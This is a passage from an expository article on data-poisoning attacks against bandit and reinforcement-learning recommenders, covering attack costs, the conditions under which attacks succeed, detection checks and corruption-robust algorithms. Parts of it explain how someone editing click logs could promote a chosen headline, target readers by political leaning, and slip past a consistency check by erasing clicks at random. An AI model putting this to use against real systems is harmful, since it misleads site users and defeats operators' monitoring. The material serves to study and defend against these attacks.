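By round 1,000, the site has shown A about 51 times without recording a click. It still retries A because A's bonus keeps growing, but only about once every 500 rounds around round 10,000, and about once every 65,000 around round one million. These retries are the only chances to correct the site's estimate of A, and the attacker has to intervene in each one. If he stops, the next reader who clicks on A raises its score, the site shows it again, and A soon recovers, though that click may not come for a long time.

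A recommender that never reduces its experimenting is harder to attack. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the site keeps showing A in 5% of rounds whatever the log contains, so over a million rounds the attacker has to erase about 30,000 clicks. The attack still works, and the site loses about 190,000 clicks. Without an attacker, it would still lose 10,000 clicks to the constant experimenting.

At realistic click rates, the attacker also gets less for the effort. If readers click on A 6% of the time and on B 4%, erasing A's clicks creates a recorded gap of only 0.04. For a million rounds, the bound rises to about 69,000 showings of A and 4,100 erased clicks, and the site misses out on at least 18,600 clicks. For 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees the attacker nothing. UCB1 needs a lot of data to tell such low rates apart, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

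### Switching to another algorithm

The attack relies on the learner's low regret, not on anything specific to UCB1. A learner with low regret, by definition, rarely picks inferior arms. An attacker who makes the target arm look best therefore has to corrupt the rewards only on those rare picks, and the stronger the learner's regret guarantee, the less he has to corrupt.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, made this precise with an attack that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker estimates how far that arm's average reward could lie above the target's and subtracts this amount from the reward. They prove that if the learner's regret would grow no faster than $\log T$ with high probability, the attack makes it pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total change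 to the rewards also of order $\log T$. In their simulations against UCB, this attack changed the rewards by much more in total than the one Jun and colleagues had tailored to that algorithm.

The site therefore can't protect itself by swapping UCB1 for another algorithm with an equally good guarantee. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that a version of the attack works even against algorithms such as Exp3, which are designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, and that the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$. The learner has a better chance against a weak adversary, who must fix his changes before he knows which arm the learner will pick.

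Updating less often doesn't prevent the attack either. Liu and Shroff also considered a learner that stores its data and updates in batches. The attacker waits until the batch is complete and then looks for the smallest set of changes that will make the learner prefer the target. Finding it is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds, the attack succeeded every time. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original rewards against $\epsilon$-greedy, less than 5% against Thompson sampling (another popular bandit algorithm) and less than 2% against UCB. (They measured size by the square root of the sum of squares.)

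### Contextual bandits, and who could get this access

Most real recommenders are contextual bandits, which use features of the reader to choose what to show, so an attacker can target one group. Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make people of one political leaning always see articles that reinforce or change their opinions, or could keep an important article from certain readers. They also describe an attack by Ma and colleagues (2018) that edits stored data so that the learner will show a chosen item to a chosen kind of user.

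Garcelon and colleagues (2020) attacked linear contextual bandits as they ran. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) explains why the ordinary attack also works in that setting. The learner keeps separate weights for each arm, so lowering the reward for arm A affects only the learner's estimates for that arm.

All these attacks assume that someone can alter recorded rewards. Jun and colleagues suggest that in a large system this could happen where the software matches each reward to the action that earned it, or where it passes the matched records to the module that updates the learner. Liu and Shroff give the example of a news site that serves readers all day and updates the learner at night, which leaves the day's records in storage for hours. An insider, or an intruder who has broken into the logging system, could alter the records at any of these points.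 Other attackers change the action instead, so that the learner picks one article but the reader sees another. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) describes this as harder to carry out than changing the reward.

An attacker who can only visit the site is much weaker, because he can't erase other people's clicks. If his accounts always click on B and never on A, B pulls ahead only when they make up more than a sixth of all visits. He needs about 1,700 visits in 10,000 rounds and 167,000 in a million, so the number he needs grows in proportion to the traffic. For an attacker who can choose which records to change after seeing them, the number of changes needed grows only logarithmically.

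An ordinary visitor has a better chance of poisoning two kinds of learner. The first is a recommender that tries each headline once and then always shows the leader. It can get stuck on B by chance, and anyone who supplied its first two visits could make that happen. The second is UCB1, which explores but uses no randomness. Someone who could see the site's click counts could calculate when it would next show A and send a fake visitor at that moment, though on a busy site a genuine reader would probably arrive first.

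### Problems with a built-in resistance

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner estimates each arm's reward separately, so an attacker can lower the estimates one at a time. If the arms share structure, lowering one estimate may raise another, and the attacker then can't promote some target arms with only a little tampering.

Wang, Xu and Wang studied linear bandits, in which each arm has known features and the learner estimates one set of weights for all arms. An arm's expected reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. They call a problem attackable for a given target arm if an attacker can make any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, the number of rounds, pick that arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker's total change to the rewards must also grow more slowly than $T$.

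Their example has three arms, which could be three headlines. The first feature would then be positive for sport and negative for politics, and the second would be how dramatic the headline is. The true weights are $(1, 1)$, the rewards are in arbitrary units, and $\alpha$ can be any number.

| Headline | Features | True reward | Reward if the weights are $(\alpha, 1)$ | Reward if the weights are $(-0.5, 0.25)$ |
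|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sport | $(1, 2)$ | 3 | $2+\alpha$ | 0 |
| Politics | $(-1, 2)$ | 1 | $2-\alpha$ | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants to promote the neutral headline. If he succeeds, the site shows it almost every time and collects so much genuine data on it that a few changes can't outweigh it. The site therefore learns that the headline's reward is 1, which fixes the second weight at 1. The attacker can still influence the first weight, $\alpha$, but the predicted rewards for sport and politics add up to 4 whatever $\alpha$ is, so lowering one raises the other. At least one of them is therefore always 2 or more, which beats the neutral headline.

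If the site had no politics headline, the attacker could succeed by feeding it rewards that fit the weights $(-2, 1)$. The sport headline would then appear to earn 0 and the neutral one would still earn 1.

The general condition asks whether any false set of weights would suit the attacker. Write $x_*$ for the target's features, $x_a$ for another arm's, $\theta$ for the true weights and $\tilde\theta$ for the false ones. The attacker looks for the largest margin $m$ such that

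$$x_*^\top\tilde\theta = x_*^\top\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_*^\top\tilde\theta \;\ge\; x_a^\top\tilde\theta + m \ \text{ for every other arm } a,$$

with a limit on the size of $\tilde\theta$. The equation means that the target's own reward stays as it is, so he pays nothing in the rounds when the learner picks it. The inequality means that the target looks better than everything else. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that the problem is attackable if and only if the best margin is greater than zero. In the example it is −1. When the margin isn't positive, even plain LinUCB resists every cheap attack, although nobody designed it to be robust.

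This resistance protects against one target at a time, so it may not help the site much. The weights in the last column of the table would promote the politics headline by leaving its reward at 1 and making both of the others look worse, so an attacker can promote it with little effort. Its true reward is the same as the neutral headline's, so the site loses just as much as it would if the attacker promoted the neutral one.

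An attacker who doesn't know the true weights can still attack a linear bandit, but he has to change the rewards by more in total. He first has to make the target look best for a while so that he can observe its unaltered rewards and work out which false weights to use. Against LinUCB, the changes made by Wang, Xu and Wang's method add up to order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, far more than $\log T$ when $T$ is large.

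### Routes, rankings and sequences of actions

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a set of items at once, such as the roads in a route or the films in a ranked list. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar condition for a successful attack. The attacker makes every item outside the target set look as bad as possible and leaves the items inside it alone. The attacker can promote the target with a reasonable amount of tampering if and only if the target then beats every other choice.

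Suppose a navigation app learns the delay on each road, and no road can have a delay above 1. An attacker wants the app to recommend a route of three roads whose true delays are 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total. A rival route has only two roads, so even if he raises both of their recorded delays to 1, its total is 2 and the app will still prefer it. He would also have to falsify the delays on his own route in nearly every round.

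Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 100 such routes on a network of 1,892 points built from Flickr data. The amount of tampering required rose in proportion to the number of rounds, and the learner hardly ever picked the attacker's route. Rankings lack this protection. If the attacker makes every item outside his list appear to get no clicks, swapping one in can only make the list look worse. The same reasoning applies to spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network without loops, because every spanning tree of a given network has the same number of links.

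The attacker's prior knowledge also matters more in combinatorial bandits. In ordinary and linear bandits, he can learn what he needs during the attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a combinatorial problem in which only one of many possible targets would work. An attacker who knows the true average rewards can go straight to that target, but one who doesn't has to steer the learner to the candidates in turn, and each new candidate requires many times more rounds than the last. The construction is artificial, but it shows that an attacker without this knowledge may be unable in practice to attack a problem that would be easy with it.

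In a bandit problem, an action doesn't affect later rounds, but in a game or a robot's movement, each action affects what happens next. Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear-bandit condition to linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and next-state probabilities are both linear in known features. Here the attacker wants the learner to follow a particular policy, which assigns an action to every state.

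He needs a false set of reward weights for each step that meets three requirements:

- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action must promise more total reward from then on than any other action, by a positive margin.
- The reward for each target action must stay at its true value.
- The weights must stay within a fixed size.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attacker can impose the policy with little tampering if and only if such weights exist. If the task lasts only one step, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

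They also tested it on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards instead of forwards. Few real tasks are linear, so they first trained a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear. The attack achieved its goal in at least 97% of the cases where the condition predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure.

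Such a prediction may be unreliable for a developer, because training the network again on the same task gave different features, and the task could come out as robust or vulnerable depending on which features were used. Resistance seems to depend on the learner's features as much as on the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also warn that the prediction may not hold for the original, non-linear task.

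### Attacks that have to stay hidden

Even an attackable problem may be safe if the site notices the attack. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a simple check. After every round, the learner calculates a range for each arm that should contain the arm's true average reward. The ranges narrow as data accumulate, but if nobody interferes, all the ranges for the same arm should have at least one value in common. If they don't, the learner raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most a chosen value, $\delta$.

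This check tends to catch the attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues. The attack leaves the first reward from each arm unchanged and then lowers the average, so the early and late ranges don't match. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the check usually caught it.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to keep every change small enough to pass. Whether he can still succeed against UCB1 or $\epsilon$-greedy depends on the very first reward that the learner records. Suppose it comes from an arm other than the target, and exceeds the target's true average by more than

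$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln\frac{\pi^2 K}{3\delta}}.$$

From then on, the attacker can lower that arm's average only as far as the check allows, which isn't enough to bring it below the target's. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that, with high probability, he then gets caught, fails to make the learner pick the target nearly all the time, or has to change the rewards by a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also describe an attack that works when the first reward is below the threshold, stays hidden, and changes the rewards by a total of only about $\log T$. Finally, they constructed randomized learners against which a hidden attack almost always succeeds, whatever the first reward is, though they designed these learners to show that this is possible, not for practical use.

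The check protects the news site much less than this result might suggest. For clicks, $\sigma$ is at most ½. With two headlines and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 1.56. A click is worth only 1, so the first reward can never exceed the threshold. The attacker who erases every click on A also passes the check, because A's recorded average stays at 0.

A site that checked its log would still find it odd that nobody ever clicked on A. The attacker can avoid this by erasing two thirds of A's clicks at random, which gives A a steady recorded rate of 0.2. This narrows the gap between the headlines' recorded rates, so the site shows A more often, up to about 1,850 times in 10,000 rounds, and he has to erase up to about 740 clicks instead of 279. In a million rounds he erases up to about 1,100. No analysis of the log can expose him, because A's records look exactly like those of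 an unpopular headline. To catch him, the site would need a separate count of A's clicks that he couldn't alter.

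## What worst-case regret bounds guarantee under attack

UCB1's guarantee assumes that each headline has a fixed click rate. Another family of algorithms has guarantees that hold for every sequence of rewards, even one that an attacker picks. But these guarantees concern the rewards that the learner records, which an attacker can falsify, so the algorithms protect less against poisoning than they seem to.

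### Learning when an adversary picks every loss

Work in this area usually counts losses instead of rewards. On the news site, a click is a loss of 0 and a non-click is a loss of 1, so regret is the same as it would be with rewards. In each round, an adversary can assign each action any loss between 0 and 1.

A learner that uses no randomness can't guarantee low regret against an adversary. The adversary can work out which headline the learner will show next and give that one a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000, while the better headline has lost at most 5,000, because only one of the two had a loss in any round. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) points out that a learner needs randomness to get any worthwhile guarantee against an adversary, and UCB1 doesn't use any randomness.

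A learner that picks at random can do much better if the adversary must set the losses before the draw. It also helps that regret compares the learner only with the best fixed action. An adversary who keeps changing which headline is better raises the learner's losses, but also raises the losses from always showing the same headline.

With full-information feedback, the standard algorithm is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, which Slivkins traces to work by Littlestone, Warmuth, Freund and Schapire in the 1990s. It keeps a running total $L_{t-1}(a)$ of each action's losses and picks action $a$ with probability

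$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(b)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each new loss multiplies an action's weight by a number below 1, so actions that keep losing fade away without ever quite reaching zero.

For two headlines and 10,000 rounds, the best setting in the analysis below is $\eta \approx 0.012$. Hedge starts by showing each headline half the time. If nobody interferes, B's total loss grows faster than A's by about 0.2 per round, so Hedge shows A about 76% of the time after 500 rounds and 99% after 2,000.

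The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives Hedge's guarantee from a single inequality. Let $X_{t,a} \ge 0$ be the numbers that the algorithm adds to its totals, which for Hedge are simply the losses. Then

$$\sum_{t}\sum_a p_t(a)X_{t,a} - \min_a \sum_t X_{t,a} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_a p_t(a)X_{t,a}^2 .$$

The left side is the learner's expected regret. The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which starts at $K$ and shrinks a lot in any round where the learner's expected loss is large. The sum is always at least the weight of the best action, so the learner's total expected loss can't be much larger than that action's total loss. The term with the squares comes from approximating the exponential function.

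Hedge's losses are at most 1, so the squares contribute at most 1 per round and the last term is at most $\eta T/2$. The best choice of $\eta$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{2T\ln K}.$$

For two headlines, the regret bound is about 118 clicks in 10,000 rounds and 1,180 in a million, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. No algorithm can guarantee much less regret when there are many actions. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any learner loses half the time on average, but the action that happens to do best loses about $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$ fewer times.

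### What it costs to see only one outcome

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, extended this approach to bandit feedback with an algorithm called Exp3. It runs Hedge on importance-weighted estimates in place of the true losses. (Their original version counts rewards and adds a fixed share of random trials. The proof here is for a later, simpler version.)

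The estimates are right on average, so the left side of the inequality still bounds the expected regret. Only the squares change. Suppose the site shows B with probability 0.1 and its loss would be 1. The estimate is then 10 if the site shows B and 0 if it doesn't, and its square is on average $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. The inequality multiplies this by B's probability of 0.1, which gives 1. The same calculation gives at most 1 for every action, however rarely the learner takes it. With $K$ actions, the squares therefore contribute up to $K$ per round, where Hedge's contributed at most 1. The last term becomes $\eta KT/2$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives

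$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

Bandit feedback multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of headlines. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 118 clicks to 167 with two headlines, and from about 300 to about 3,000 with 100 headlines.

Auer and colleagues also proved that every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problem. If one action is better than the rest by only about $\sqrt{K/T}$, $T$ rounds aren't enough to find it reliably. A later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate without the extra logarithmic factor in Exp3's bound.

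These bounds hold on average over many runs, and a single run of Exp3 can do much worse. Because its estimates vary so much, its regret might be as large as order $T^{3/4}$. Auer and colleagues therefore designed Exp3.P, a more cautious version whose regret is, with high probability, of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Classifiers and the Littlestone dimension

If a spam filter can choose from $K$ rules for sorting emails, a regret bound that depends on $\ln K$ is useless when $K$ is infinite. The bound can instead use the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make even when one of the rules sorts every email correctly.

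The adversary can present an email, let the learner predict its label, and then announce that the prediction was wrong, as long as some rule in the class $H$ fits every label announced so far. The Littlestone dimension $L(H)$ is defined using binary trees with an input at each fork and a different label on each of the fork's two branches. The class shatters such a tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in $H$. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that $H$ shatters.

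Suppose the rules are "mark an email as spam if it contains at least $c$ links", where $c$ is a whole number from 1 to 8. The adversary starts with an email that contains four links. Whichever label he announces, four of the eight rules still fit. His second email leaves two rules and his third leaves one, so the dimension is 3. If the cutoff could be any number on a continuous scale, he could keep halving the remaining range forever, and the dimension would be infinite. A class of rules can therefore be impossible to learn against an adversary even if, like this one, it is easy to learn from independent examples from a fixed source.

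When some rule in the class is always right, a learner can make at most $L(H)$ mistakes by predicting the label whose surviving rules have the larger dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

With bandit feedback, the learner finds out only whether its prediction was right. This makes no difference with two labels, since "wrong" gives away the answer. But if a mail program sorts messages into $k$ folders, "wrong" rules out only one of them. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that a learner can still limit itself to

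$$4k\ln(k)\,L(H)$$

mistakes, or about $92\,L(H)$ for 10 folders. For some classes, every learner must expect at least $(k-1)L(H)/2$, so the bound is tight apart from the logarithm and the constant.

If no rule is always right, we measure how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule. With full information, this excess is of order $\sqrt{L(H)\,T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Bandit feedback multiplies it by about $\sqrt k$, much as in Exp3.

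An attacker who reports spam as legitimate can leave no rule that fits every label. Then only the bound on excess mistakes applies, and it compares the filter with the rule that best fits the reports, including the false ones.

### Low regret on false records

Exp3's guarantee has the same limitation. The learner receives only the loss reported after each action. If an attacker changes that loss, the learner behaves exactly as it would if the false losses were real, and its guarantee applies to the false losses. Ma and Zhou build on this observation in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*.

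As in the attacks on UCB1, their attacker leaves the target alone and makes every other action look bad, here by raising its loss to 1. Suppose the target's own loss is always at least $\rho$ below 1. Each time the learner picks something else, it adds at least $\rho$ to its regret on the falsified losses. If its guarantee limits that regret to $MT^{\alpha}$, for some constant $M$, it can pick other actions at most

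$$\frac{MT^{\alpha}}{\rho}$$

times on average. The attacker changes a loss by at most 1 on each of those occasions, so the same expression bounds his total cost. For Exp3, $\alpha$ is ½ and the cost grows only as $\sqrt T$.

If the attacker on the news site again erases every click on A, the recorded gap between the headlines' click rates is 0.4. Exp3's regret on these records is at most 167 in 10,000 rounds, so it shows A at most $167/0.4 \approx 416$ times, and the attacker erases at most about 250 clicks. Measured by the clicks readers actually made, the site's regret is at least 1,900. Exp3's guarantee still holds, because it bounds regret on the recorded clicks.

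Over a million rounds, the attacker erases up to 2,500 clicks and the site loses about 199,000. The limit for UCB1 was 417 erased clicks, so the attacker may have to erase more against Exp3, but the site still ends up showing B almost all the time.

The attack is harder if the target loses 1 in every round, because the attacker can't make the other actions look worse than that. He then has to lower the target's losses as well, by an amount that shrinks over time. If he lowers them too little, the learner can't distinguish the target from the other actions, and if he lowers them too much, he makes large changes in nearly every round. With the best compromise, his changes to the losses add up to order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ against Exp3. Ma and Zhou also prove that if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm he faces, this total must sometimes be at least order $T^{\alpha}$.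 In the easier case, no such attacker can improve on their method by more than a constant factor. Whether a smaller total is possible in the harder case is an open question.

The experiments ran the attack against Exp3 with two arms and a million rounds. When the better arm always had a loss of 0 and the arm the attacker wanted picked always had a loss of 0.5, Exp3 picked the target arm about 14,500 times without an attack and 985,000 times under attack. The attack changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. When the target arm always had a loss of 1, Exp3 still picked it 924,000 times under attack, but the total change rose to 114,000.

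They also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that allows for a chosen amount of corruption. In the easier problem, ExpRb picked the attacker's target 98% of the time when it allowed for total corruption of $\sqrt T = 1{,}000$. When it allowed for about 250,000, that fell to 63% and the attacker's total corruption rose to 368,000. But with an allowance that large, ExpRb loses Exp3's usual regret rate.

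These attacks need little corruption because the attacker sees which action the learner took. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that an attacker who has to act before the learner chooses must corrupt the best action's reward in every round. On the news site, he would have to erase all 6,000 clicks that A would get if the site always showed it, not just the 250 or so it gets while the site avoids it.

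The same paper measures the learner's regret on the true rewards instead of the recorded ones, which is the measure that matters to the site. But even low regret on the true rewards doesn't stop every attacker. Suppose A's true click rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.59. Showing B in all 10,000 rounds loses only 100 clicks, which is within the 167 that Exp3's bound allows. Ma and Zhou give the extreme case of two equally popular products, where a site that always recommends the attacker's product has no regret, even though the other seller loses all his recommendations.

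### Losses that depend on earlier actions

Standard regret asks what the learner would have lost if it had acted differently while everyone else behaved the same. But readers and attackers respond to what the site has already done. Suppose B is sensational, and readers who have just seen it trust the site less and click less on whatever comes next:

| Previous headline | Click rate on A | Click rate on B |
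|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In each round, B gets more clicks than A, whatever the site showed last. A site that always shows B therefore has zero regret by the standard definition. But it gets 0.3 clicks per round, while a site that always showed A would get 0.5, a difference of 2,000 clicks over 10,000 rounds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to count such losses. Write $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the loss in round $t$, which may now depend on every action so far. Policy regret is

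$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

The second sum replaces the learner's whole history with action $a$. Standard regret replaces only the current action and keeps the learner's own past.

No bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$ against every adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues consider an action that the learner picks first with some probability $p > 0$. If the learner picks it first, all actions have a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise they all have a loss of 0. The standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round. The policy regret is about $pT$, and the learner cannot undo its first choice. A rival who retaliates forever against a site that once ran a hostile story would be such an adversary.

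An adversary can also exploit Exp3 itself by running a copy of the algorithm and setting each headline's loss equal to the probability that the copy would show it. Exp3 then drifts towards showing both headlines equally often and loses about half a click per round. If the site had shown A throughout, the copy would have learned to avoid A, and A's losses would have fallen towards zero.

The learner can do better if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions. It can then keep each action for a batch of rounds and update once, on the batch's average loss. If the news site shows the same headline 100 times in a row, every showing after the first follows the same headline, so the site records about 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B and learns that A is better. Updating once per batch slows learning, and with Exp3, policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. Dekel, Ding and colleagues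 (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Limited memory is a reasonable assumption about readers' moods, but an attacker can keep records indefinitely.

### Tracking drift means tracking the attacker

The best fixed action is also a poor standard when the world changes, as when the two headlines' click rates swapped halfway through. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare the learner with the best action in each round instead. This measure is known as dynamic regret. Since no learner can keep it low if the rewards change without limit, they cap the total change at a variation budget $V$:

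$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\big|\mu_{t+1,a}-\mu_{t,a}\big| \le V,$$

where $\mu_{t,a}$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in round $t$. One swap between 0.6 and 0.4 uses 0.2 of the budget.

The lowest dynamic regret that a learner can guarantee is of order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a logarithm in $K$. With a fixed budget, the average loss per round still falls towards zero. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, the learner never catches up.

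To achieve this rate, Besbes and colleagues use Rexp3, which restarts Exp3 from scratch every $\Delta$ rounds. Ignoring logarithms, Exp3's regret against the best fixed action in each stretch is about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$, which adds up to $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ over the $T/\Delta$ stretches. Comparing with a fixed action misses some of the drift within each stretch, which adds at most $2V\Delta$ to the total regret. Shortening the stretches reduces this second term but increases the first. The two balance when $\Delta$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and both are then of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the headlines' rates swap five times in 10,000 rounds, $V$ is 1 and Rexp3 restarts about every 520 rounds.

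Rexp3 requires $V$ in advance. The method in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) has dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithms, without requiring $S$, the number of times the best action changes. But *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that on some problems without noise, a single algorithm designed to match the best rate for every budget, without being given that budget, must incur a penalty of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$.

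None of these methods distinguishes a change in readers' tastes from a change in the records. Suppose the attacker leaves the records alone for 5,000 rounds, then starts erasing clicks on A. By then, A's estimated total loss is on average 1,000 below B's. Each further round narrows the gap by about 0.4, so ordinary Exp3 takes about 2,500 more rounds to switch to B. But Rexp3 discards A's earlier loss estimates at its next restart, which is at most 520 rounds away.

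Restarts let the attacker mislead the learner sooner, but they also make it harder to keep the learner misled. After each restart, the site tries both headlines again, and the attacker has to erase a new batch of clicks on A. For a fixed $V$, Rexp3's regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, so Ma and Zhou's bound on the attacker's cost rises from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{2/3}$.

A better tracking algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker's fake students can leave the same records as the real ones who arrive at the start of term. Either change uses 0.16 of the variation budget. The site has to switch to B when the students are real to keep its dynamic regret low, so it will switch just as readily when they are fake. A smaller $V$ makes Rexp3 restart less often, which only delays both switches.

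## Bounds that grow with the amount of corruption

Exp3's guarantee holds under attack only because it counts falsified clicks as real. To serve its readers, a site needs a bound on the genuine clicks it loses. No useful bound can hold against every attacker, since someone who rewrites the whole log can make any headline look best. Researchers therefore prove bounds that grow with the corruption budget, the total amount by which the attacker changes the feedback.

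### Two ways to count the budget

Write $r_{t,a}$ for the true reward of action $a$ in round $t$, and $\tilde r_{t,a}$ for the reward that the learner would record if it picked $a$. The literature uses two totals:

$$C=\sum_{t}\big|\tilde r_{t,a_t}-r_{t,a_t}\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\max}=\sum_{t}\max_a\big|\tilde r_{t,a}-r_{t,a}\big|.$$

$C$ counts only changes to rewards that the learner collects. It suits a strong adversary, who sees the learner's action before changing any rewards. $C_{\max}$ suits a weak adversary, who must choose the changes before the action is drawn. It counts the largest change in each round, even if the learner picks a different action. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point out that $C$ is never larger than $C_{\max}$, so a bound in terms of $C$ is stronger than the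 same bound in terms of $C_{\max}$.

$C_{\max}$ can be much larger than $C$. In the attack on Exp3 described earlier, $C$ is at most about 250 over 10,000 rounds, while $C_{\max}$ is about 6,000. A guarantee of losing no more than $C_{\max}$ clicks is useless here, because the site can lose at most 2,000.

The two totals are equal against UCB1, because a weak adversary who knows the log can predict the next headline and prepare a change for that headline alone. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced this model of corruption in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, and they give this predictability as the reason several refinements of UCB offer no protection. If the learner draws its action at random, the weak adversary has to guess. When the learner shows A with probability 5%, he has to prepare about 20 changes to A for each one that reaches the log, while a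 strong adversary still needs only one.

The right adversary model depends on the attacker's access. Bounds for weak adversaries apply to someone who runs fake accounts. He sees the headline before he reacts, but he could have written down his rule, such as "click on B, ignore A", before the visit, so each fake visit adds at most 1 to $C_{\max}$. An insider who edits the log afterwards is a strong adversary, because he can choose which records to change.

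### A loss that no learner can avoid

Even a weak adversary can force a loss in proportion to his budget. In one possible world, A's click rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and in another the rates are swapped. In either world the attacker erases a third of the better headline's clicks at random, so that both headlines record a rate of 0.4. This uses up 0.2 of his budget per round on average. The site can't tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them it shows the worse headline at least half the time and loses at least 0.1 clicks per round. Until the budget runs out, the site loses at least half a click for each unit the attacker spends. Lykouris and colleagues make the same argument with two arms whose rewards differ by 1. The argument holds even if the learner knows the budget in advance.

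This is a loss of genuine clicks. Exp3's bound on recorded clicks contains no such term, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) explains why the two results don't conflict. In the corrupted rounds, Exp3 can do better than the best fixed action on the falsified rewards. Those gains offset its losses in the honest rounds, but the falsified clicks are worth nothing to the site.

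Against a weak adversary, switching from recorded to true rewards changes the regret by at most $2C_{\max}$, because the attacker can overstate the rewards of the actions that the learner took by $C_{\max}$ and understate those of the best action by the same amount. Exp3 therefore already has a guarantee on genuine clicks. With a weak budget of 279 over 10,000 rounds, the site loses at most $167 + 558 = 725$ clicks on average. A strong adversary with the same budget can make it lose 1,900.

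Exp3 learns slowly when nobody interferes. With the two headlines and 100 million rounds, its regret bound is about 16,700 clicks, compared with about 740 for UCB1. The algorithms below are designed to learn nearly as fast as UCB1 on uncorrupted data and to get worse only gradually as corruption increases.

### Learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB1. The learner tries the arms in rotation and keeps a confidence interval for each one, with a half-width of about $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ after $n$ trials. It drops an arm for good once the arm's interval lies entirely below another's. Without protection, an attacker who corrupts a few early rewards can make the learner drop the best arm.

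If the budget has a known upper bound $C$, the learner can add $C/n$ to each half-width, because corruption of $C$ can move an average over $n$ trials by at most $C/n$. With high probability, the learner then never drops the best arm, but it takes longer to drop the others, even if no attack comes.

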